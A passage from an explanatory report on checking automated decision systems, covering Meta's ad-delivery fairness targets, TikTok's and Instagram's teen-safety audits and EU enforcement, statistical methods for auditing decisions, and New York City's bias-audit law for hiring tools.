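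The settlement permitted this because its targets set no minimum for the number of people reached. The targets also counted impressions instead of people. An advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has equal impressions for each sex. Each advert counted equally towards the targets, however many impressions it had. Under the 81% target, Meta could leave 19% of adverts uncorrected. In the set of about 33,000 political adverts that Imana and colleagues used as an illustration, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers had no evidence that Meta left the largest adverts uncorrected, but nobody could rule this out from Guidehouse's published percentages.

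Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit adverts, where it has no binding target. The hair advert's audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS, 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as a housing advert, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert. Under the job and credit declarations, the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. This was only one advert with three audiences, but it suggests that an advertiser who read that VRS "applies" to jobs would expect more than it delivered.

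The researchers also tried splitting the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did. Ordinary advertisers often don't know the race of the people they target, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. But Meta could use its own estimates to split budgets automatically. The loss of reach therefore seems to come from how Meta built VRS rather than from making the audience fairer.

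Of the systems in this account, VRS comes closest to a case where the reported compliance was accurate but the outcome was still disappointing. Meta met the targets it had negotiated with the Justice Department, an outside experiment broadly supported its figures, and the skew in housing adverts fell. However, the targets did not cover how many people would see those adverts.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

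Regulators have not set comparable limits for the feeds of videos and posts that the same kind of software assembles. Instead, Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of its own service at least once a year, including how its recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The platform must also pay an outside auditor to judge each year whether it has met its obligations under the Act.

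TikTok's 2025 assessment covers "Concentrated Content", the company's term for similar videos that each follow the rules but may harm people through repetition. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what a person sees and affect their wellbeing. It rates the severity of its "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high and their probability as likely. It rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium.

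Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok supported that last rating. TikTok's main safeguard is *dispersion*, software meant to avoid showing someone a series of similar videos on a sensitive theme. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the medium rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works. TikTok also measures how many people use the controls that users operate themselves, but not what effect those controls have.

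The same rating covers several different risks for adults and minors. TikTok may have better internal evidence, and nothing suggests that its removal figures are false. But a reader could not work out from the assessment how likely a 14-year-old who lingers on one video about weight loss is to see 20 more, and would have to observe the feed to find out.

### Test accounts on TikTok

In a *test-account audit*, researchers outside the company create accounts with set characteristics and record what the platform shows them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published one called *Deadly by Design* in December 2022. Its researchers opened eight accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, two in each of four English-speaking countries. One account in each pair had a username that referred to losing weight. For 30 minutes, the researchers paused on and liked any video about body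 image or mental health.

TikTok showed one account a video about suicide within 2.6 minutes and another account content on eating disorders within eight minutes. On average, it showed the accounts a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds. TikTok replied that the accounts did not reflect how real people behave or what they see, and that the researchers had not separated harmful videos from positive ones, such as stories of recovery.

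Both objections have some merit. Few teenagers like every video on a single theme, and eight accounts can't show what is typical. The audit also did not establish how much of the content was recommended because of the researchers' likes and how much any new account would have received. It did show that the feed could respond to an apparent 13-year-old's interest in these subjects within minutes.

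Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) made a better comparison. With two research partners, Amnesty ran more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. Some accounts watched videos about mental health for longer, and others showed no interest in them. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to the first group were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume shown to the second. Since the accounts otherwise behaved alike, this is good evidence that the recommender system responded to viewing time. As with test accounts generally, the programmed accounts may not have watched videos as real teenagers would.

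### Instagram's teen safety tools

Meta has published a long list of safety tools for teenagers on Instagram. In September 2025, a group led by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who has testified against the company, tested them. The group included university researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy and several child safety organisations, some founded by bereaved parents. Its report was called *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*.

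The testers used accounts posing as teenagers and adults to create the situations that each tool was supposed to prevent. They could test 47 of the 53 tools they identified.

| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

Instagram blocked some searches for material on eating disorders and self-harm, but testers could get around the blocks by slightly changing the spelling. Anyone who only checked that the blocks existed would have missed this.

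Meta said that the report misrepresented how its tools worked and how parents and teenagers used them. It also said that teenagers with its protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the tools fail, because the testers counted every tool equally and a few effective ones might produce most of the benefit. The 64% also combines tools that don't work with tools that Meta has withdrawn, which are different kinds of failure. Meta's claim concerned averages among real users, which test accounts can't measure. The testers' result shows that a list of safety features is a poor guide to what each feature does.

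### The European cases in late 2026

The European Commission has tested TikTok's feed. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", which are long runs of similar and potentially harmful videos.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators spent two and a half years on their methods. They obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as diet diaries, because they were concerned about repetition. They found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the effect of tapping "not interested"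 wore off. They also said that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments.

*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the European Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want.

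This was the third preliminary finding against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned features such as endless scrolling, and TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The second, in July, concerned the protection of minors. TikTok can still contest all three.

On 10 July the European Commission told Meta to change features of Facebook and Instagram that officials considered addictive, and warned of a heavy fine (The Brussels Times, *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine*, 2026). The features included endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). In a separate case, the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam adverts (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily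 finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

Meta settled another matter with the European Commission by committing in early December to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge its moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. An inspector can check much of this by trying to file a report, but the commitments do not change the feed.

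### From exposure to harm

The test accounts and the Commission's analysis are evidence of what the platforms showed, but they don't establish that the videos made anybody ill. Test accounts have no mood to measure, and studies of real teenagers have a different problem. Teenagers who are already unhappy may watch more sad videos, and the feed will then show them more. Their feeds would be darker even if the videos had no effect on them.

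The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem because the Commission can find that TikTok failed to assess or reduce a serious risk without proving that the feed harmed a particular person. A finding against TikTok would therefore not settle the medical question, though the Commission says that rabbit holes can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults.

An experiment on real users would provide better evidence, and TikTok appears to have run something close to one. Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old, died by suicide in February 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin, citing Bloomberg's account of an internal TikTok review, reports that he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A document stating that TikTok had introduced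 the changes would have been true, even though about one user in ten did not have them.

His death alone can't show what the changes would have prevented. But if TikTok assigned people to the control group at random, it could compare the two groups to learn whether the changes reduced exposure and, with suitable measures of wellbeing, whether they reduced harm. In August 2026, US senators asked the company to explain why it had withheld the feature.

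American courts have had to address harm more directly. In March 2026, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026). The jury found causation only for one person, by the standard of a civil trial, and its verdict does not estimate how many other users the platforms have harmed.

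A much larger case ended without such a finding when Meta agreed on 26 August to settle with state attorneys general during a trial in Oakland, California. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, report that the settlement covers claims by 47 states. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, gives a maximum of $17.1 billion.

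The settlement binds Meta to changes in its products. These include a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, restrictions at night, fewer notifications and the option of a chronological feed, according to Stonelake (2026), in *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government*. Stonelake, a former Meta director who has sued the company, notes that Meta has consistently disputed that its designs contribute to harm. Meta has six months to comply, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Test accounts could show whether the limits and the chronological feed work as promised, but finding out whether teenagers are better off will require data on teenagers.

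## Checks on behaviour that could have caught these failures

Opening test accounts is one of several ways to check how a system behaves without reading its code. An organisation can also redo a sample of decisions, run the system without acting on its output, submit paired applications, compare outcomes between groups, track appeals, or release the system in stages. None of these methods is new and most are cheap, but each misses faults that another would catch.

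### Deciding a random sample again

An organisation can check a system's decisions by having reviewers decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the system's answers. The reviewers work from the original evidence, such as payslips. The organisation needs a complete list of the system's decisions, the evidence behind each one, and the rule that the system should have followed. The check measures the share of sampled decisions that the reviewers would have made differently.

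If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no wrong ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system has a 20% error rate, a sample of 30 cases would contain no errors only about once in 800 tries. At the 93% error rate that Michigan found in its first review of MiDAS, a sample of two cases would contain no errors only about once in 200 tries. Detecting rare errors requires much larger samples.

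| True error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, reviewers who find no errors in *n* cases can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The true rate could therefore be nearly 10% after 30 clean cases, or 1% after 300. This limit matters for frontier models because their worst failures are rare. When reviewers do find errors, they can estimate the rate from the sample. For example, 20 errors in 100 cases suggest a rate of 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points.

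Services Australia, which took over the work of Human Services, recorded how long its staff needed to recalculate a sample of debts. According to documents on Right to Know, a website for freedom of information requests, the average ranged from about 1.5 to 4.5 hours per debt, depending on the type of case. At the slower rate, one full-time employee could recalculate 100 debts in about 12 weeks. That is little staff time for a scheme like Robodebt, which officials expected to save billions.

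The quality of the recalculations was a bigger problem. Services Australia checked 506 of them and found only 62% accurate. Suppose that reviewers wrongly overturn 10% of correct decisions and miss 10% of wrong ones. If the true error rate is 90%, they will report 82%, which is close to the truth. If it is 2%, they will report 11.6%, and most of the errors they report will be their own mistakes. Careless reviewers could still have exposed Robodebt, but they would be useless for checking a system that is nearly always right. One remedy is to have two people decide each case separately and a third settle any disagreement.

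Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as a wrong decision. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), in most of the cases the state reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A reviewer who asked only whether the state had overpaid someone would have upheld many of those fraud findings. Managers should therefore write down the definition before the review begins.

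### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, staff keep deciding live cases as before while the organisation stores the system's outputs without showing them to staff. Analysts later compare the outputs with what happened or with an expert's decision. This gives error rates for the real mix of cases at the settings the organisation intends to use, as in the silent tests of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine.

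Analysts can count how many applications a system flags before anyone investigates whether the flags are right. Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they screened, or 14 in every 200. If a silent run of the reweighted Smart Check had flagged 30 of the first 200 applications, the city would have known within days that the threshold was too low.

To measure bias, analysts need to investigate a random sample of the unflagged cases as well as the flagged ones. If they investigate only the flagged cases, they learn how many flags were wrong but not how many problems the system missed.

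A shadow run cannot show how people will respond to a system, because they don't see its output. A shadow run of Robodebt would have exposed the false debts, but it would not have shown that about 60% of people would fail to answer the letter. Similarly, a hospital cannot use one to learn whether nurses will ignore the alerts.

### Paired applications

Someone who suspects that a trait affects decisions can submit two applications that are identical except for that trait. The tester should submit them at nearly the same time, in random order, and repeat this with many applicants. Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs to a lender and both applicants get the same answer in 170. In 22 of the other 30 pairs the lender approves only the white applicant, and in eight only the Black applicant. If race made no difference, those 30 pairs would be like 30 coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would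 occur about 1.6% of the time.

The Student Borrower Protection Center's quotes from Upstart did not fully meet this design, because they were based on one credit report and took two and a half months to collect. A lender can avoid the delay by running both versions through the same model on the same day.

Even a perfect paired test measures only the effect of the trait the tester changed. It can't detect a gap that comes from differences in income, credit history and other things the test holds constant. The pairs can also be unrealistic, as Upstart complained.

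### Test accounts

Researchers can apply the same idea to a feed by using test accounts that differ in one characteristic or habit. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used automated browsers on computers inside the country, with the language set to Kyrgyz. It isolated each browser and used each account only once, so that one viewing history could not affect the next. It recorded recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and the sidebar.

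Newer audits use AI agents as the users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases its simulated people on survey data and compares each one with itself under different conditions. This should cancel out any oddities in the agent's behaviour, but only if they are the same in each condition, which is plausible but not certain.

Audit results may not stay accurate for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes about nine person-months of attempts to reproduce earlier studies of the platform, and reports that its behaviour had changed significantly in three years. Records obtained for the paper under European data protection law also suggested that, in some set-ups, TikTok's recommender might ignore explicit actions by the test accounts. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that such actions have no effect for ordinary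 users.

Cost also limits what an audit can cover. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which examined advertising to minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location and collected its main data over ten days. Each simulated teenager had a single interest, though most real teenagers have several. The accounts were also new, and TikTok adjusts its recommendations as it learns about a user.

Researchers often hide from a platform that their accounts are fake, because it might treat the accounts differently if it knew. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that this may require researchers to misrepresent themselves. The platform can avoid most of these problems by comparing groups of its own users, as TikTok apparently could when it withheld safeguards from about a tenth of its users.

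### Comparing outcomes between groups

An organisation that keeps a log of its decisions can count how often each group gets the favourable outcome, then check whether any gap is larger than chance would explain. It needs to know people's groups or estimate them, as Upstart's monitor did from surnames and addresses. To detect a gap between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

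*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If a lender approves 50% of one group and 45% of another, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,560 people per group. If the approval rates are 50% and 40%, it gives about 380 per group.

Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check included fewer than 1,600 applications, which looks small for detecting a difference in how the system treated men and women. If it wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would have needed nearly 3,200 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably.

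A gap too large to be chance may still not be unlawful or even unfair. Relman Colfax, for example, measured Upstart's approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. A check can also miss a disparity by measuring only one outcome. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) reports that the monitor found disparities in approvals but none in pricing, so comparing only interest rates would have missed the problem.

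Some organisations never run these checks. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

### The borrowers nobody lent to

Lenders also have difficulty checking their models' predictions about applicants they refused. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a bank that automatically approves small online loans, mostly under $1,000, and knows only how well its model predicts repayment among the people it approved.

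This problem doesn't affect the comparison of approval rates. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, approval rates don't depend on repayment, so a lender can measure them directly. The problem arises when the lender wants to know how many *good* borrowers it refused in each group.

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender approves 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The lender's records don't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If half of those refused in each group would have, the lender wrongly refused 27% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, and 45% of those in group B. But if only a tenth of those refused in group B would have repaid, the figure for that group falls to 14%, and the lender looks harder on group A.

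Lenders commonly use *reject inference*, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes, for instance by extrapolating from approved borrowers. This works if refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. They might not have, particularly if staff refused them because of something the records leave out.

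The only direct test of the model's refusals is to lend to some randomly chosen people it would refuse. The bank may be able to afford this with small loans. If it lent $1,000 each to 200 of them and 40% repaid nothing, it would lose $80,000, and defaulting would also hurt the borrowers. With mortgages, the bank's losses and the harm to borrowers would probably be too great.

### Appeals and reversals

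Most public agencies already collect the data for this check. They need to count how many decisions people appeal and how many of those reviewers change, then compare these figures, which are easy to misread, with those for other kinds of decision.

In its 2015 pilot of Robodebt, Human Services noted that appeals were below the normal rate. Glenn reports in an appendix that there were 45 appeals from 2,600 people, or about 2%, and that nine were later withdrawn. Reviewers had finished eight by the time staff wrote up the results, and had changed the debt in seven. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, so they did not prove a disaster, but the low appeal rate did not show that the debts were accurate either. If reviewers changed seven in every eight appealed debts and nobody examined the other 98%, the true error rate could have been anything from under 2% to over 99%.

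Michigan offers a rare chance to compare appealed fraud cases with unappealed ones. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld 8% of the appealed fraud findings and sided with the agency in 21% of other cases. The fraud figure was therefore less unusual than it looks on its own. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency later reviewed fraud cases that nobody had appealed, and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had resolved alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The error rate found on appeal was somewhat too high as an estimate for the unappealed cases overall, but roughly right for the fully automated decisions.

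Appeals are of little use if nobody collects the results. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 unpublished decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which Australia's tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted averaging. A May 2018 recommendation against challenging one ruling included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, had never read the tribunal's key 2017 ruling against the debts.

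The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments set up systems to identify important tribunal decisions and alert senior officials to them. Justice Kyrou described legislation for a replacement tribunal whose president would have to tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou would "like to think" that such a tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, but conceded that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling the case.

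### Staged release with a rule for stopping

An organisation can limit the damage from a bad system by first using it on a small share of cases. Before this limited release, the organisation should decide what to measure, what result would end the release, and who has the authority to end it. For example, an agency might use the system for 1,000 decisions, have reviewers recheck 50 chosen at random, and stop if five or more of those 50 are wrong.

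| True error rate | Chance that the agency stops |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 98% |

The rule would almost never stop a good system and would nearly always stop a terrible one. It would usually let the release continue at 5%, so an agency that considers 5% unacceptable needs a larger sample or a lower limit.

Human Services released Robodebt's online system in stages, starting with about 1,000 cases in July 2016. But it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, so it had little basis for setting a limit on their number.

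The first stage may also differ from later ones. Glenn points out that the discrepancies staff handled manually before the online system were generally higher-risk cases, and that everyone who responded had spoken to a compliance officer. Neither was true of the later rollout, so the experience with manual handling made the online system look safer than it was. Some harms, such as defaults on a five-year loan, also take too long to appear in a short first stage.

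### Which checks suited which cases

The table gives one check for each system and the earliest point at which someone could realistically have carried it out.

| System | Check | When the data existed | Who could have run it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recalculate a random sample of debts | 2014 | Human Services | Found the wrong amounts, but not the legal fault |
| MiDAS | Decide a random sample of fraud findings again | Late 2013 | The agency or state auditors | Found the fault |
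| Upstart | Compare approval rates by group | By 2017 | Upstart, or the federal regulator with its data | Raised a question |
| Earnest | Compare approval rates by group | By 2017 | Earnest | Raised a question |
| Smart Check | Shadow run of the reweighted model | Before the 2023 pilot | Amsterdam | Found the excess flags and raised a question about bias |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Shadow run at each hospital | When the hospital installed it | The hospital, with or without Epic | Found the low accuracy |
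| Facebook housing adverts | Different adverts with identical targeting | Before the 2019 settlement | Facebook, or anyone buying adverts | Found the skew |
| Meta's VRS | The same advert with and without VRS | From 2023 | Meta, or anyone buying adverts | Found the loss of reach |
| TikTok's feed | Test accounts with different viewing habits | By 2022 | TikTok or outside researchers | Found repetition and raised a question about harm |
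| Instagram's teen tools | Test accounts that try to get past each tool | When Meta released each tool | Meta or outside testers | Found the tools that failed |

In most cases, the organisation that ran the system could have checked it before or soon after release. The checks were best at finding faults when there was an agreed right answer, such as the size of a debt. For lending and TikTok's feed, they could show a pattern but not that it was unlawful or harmful.

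### Hindsight and false alarms

It is easy to choose the right check once you know how a case ended. Glenn acknowledged that many risks in Robodebt were easier to identify with hindsight. This objection is weakest for checks that somebody chose at the time. Human Services compared averaged debts with manual ones before Robodebt began, and Amsterdam planned to look for bias in its pilot. Recalculating a few debts is also an obvious check for any system that calculates debts.

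Hindsight is a bigger problem when someone has to guess where the fault lies before running the check. Amsterdam didn't think to look for bias against full-time parents, and a city can't test every possible group. Testing more groups also turns up more gaps by chance. Repeating a test has the same effect. A lender whose model treats everyone alike still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if it runs a fresh test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

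All of the systems in the table had a known problem, so they can't show how often the same checks would flag sound systems. Suppose ten of 100 systems have a serious fault, and a check flags nine of them but also 20% of the other 90. It would raise 27 alarms, 18 of them false. An organisation that shut down a system after every alarm would soon stop running the check. It makes more sense to take a larger sample after the first alarm, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

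### Why outsiders appear to find almost everything

Outsiders found 95% of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, although organisations ought to find many of their own failures if these checks are so cheap. A public database can greatly exaggerate the outsiders' share if the failures that companies find themselves rarely become public. As a hypothetical example, suppose that companies' own monitoring catches 700 of every 1,000 failures, and that 2% of those, or 14, become public. Outsiders find the other 300, and 90% of those, or 270, become public. Outsiders would then account for 95% of the public cases even though the companies had found 70% of all failures.

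Companies might actually find a far smaller share of failures. Mumtaz and colleagues describe their sample as publicly visible failures, not a census.

The study's coding also accounts for part of the 17-fold gap in compliance with the EU's monitoring rule between the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves and the rest, such as those discovered by journalists. A company that detected its own failure had already supplied some of the evidence that it was monitoring.

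Mumtaz and colleagues correctly report that chance is extremely unlikely to explain the difference, but a test for chance can't detect a link the researchers created by using the same information twice. The gap was much smaller under the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, for which the study also considered matters such as whether the company withdrew the system. About 96% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58% of the others. This comparison is probably a better guide, although companies that monitor their systems may simply be better run in other ways.

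The study nevertheless projects that compliance with the EU's monitoring rule could rise from below 10% to above 85% if other companies resembled those 24 cases. It states that the projection is not causal, but the circular coding makes it doubtful even as a rough estimate. Measuring how often organisations catch their own failures would require internal fault records from companies chosen regardless of whether they had ever had a public failure.

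## When a required test becomes another document

A government can require organisations to run checks that they would otherwise skip. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The audit checks a tool's behaviour by comparing how often it favours applicants of different sexes and races. But employers largely decide whether the law covers them, and the law lets them keep using a tool however badly it does in the audit.

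### Who has to test, and what they publish

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess candidates for a job or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets that condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

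The definition therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% is outside the law, but the law would apply if the employer split that 60% equally between the interview and a written test. An applicant could hardly tell which weighting the employer had used.

A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for another process, but the employer need not offer one unless a different law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

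The main result in each audit is the *impact ratio*, the adverse impact ratio with the most successful group as the comparison. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio.

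### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant might. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's documents. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

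They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have posted nothing because it used no such tool, because it had decided that the law did not cover its tool, or because it had an audit and kept it private. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply.

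Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could help an applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had posted an audit with low ratios and removed it before the students began searching, though it may have stopped using the tool. The interviews can't show how common withholding is, but the published audits probably overrepresent good results.

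### How an audit can follow the rules and miss bias

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, and had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because each report contains many ratios. At that rate, a report with 30 independent ratios would have about an even chance of including at least one that low.

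Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another case the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Results like these don't measure how the tool treats real applicants.

Audits based on real records can also mislead. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also let an audit exclude certain past data, such as particular periods, if the summary discloses this.

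For tools that score applicants, an audit based on the median score can miss a gap at the employer's real cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 260 men and 240 women are above the median. The auditor would correctly publish a ratio for women of 48% ÷ 52%, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 65 men and 35 women, the ratio for interviews is 7% ÷ 13%, or 0.54.

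In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, which adds more uncertainty. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and half the men. Suppose another 50 applicants were of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%. If it advanced them, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

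When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios, 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

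### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the right department.

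*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one of these callers was advised to complain to the employer. City officials had taken their 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit.

In 2024 a city spokesperson said the department had received no complaints about the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Like the low appeal rate in the Robodebt pilot, this was weak evidence that there were no problems. Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, and those who tried to complain may have reached the wrong office.

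The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

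The city may now enforce the law more actively. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. That forecast is about the department's work in general. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

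In Illinois, by contrast, human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer there can therefore break the law by using a tool that discriminates, even if its paperwork is complete.

### Why minimum compliance can pay

Burnat and Davidson's economic model helps explain why a required document can leave the harm in place. In their model, an AI vendor documents no more than its customers require. If the vendor also reduces risk by less than would be best for society, they call this *proxy compliance*.

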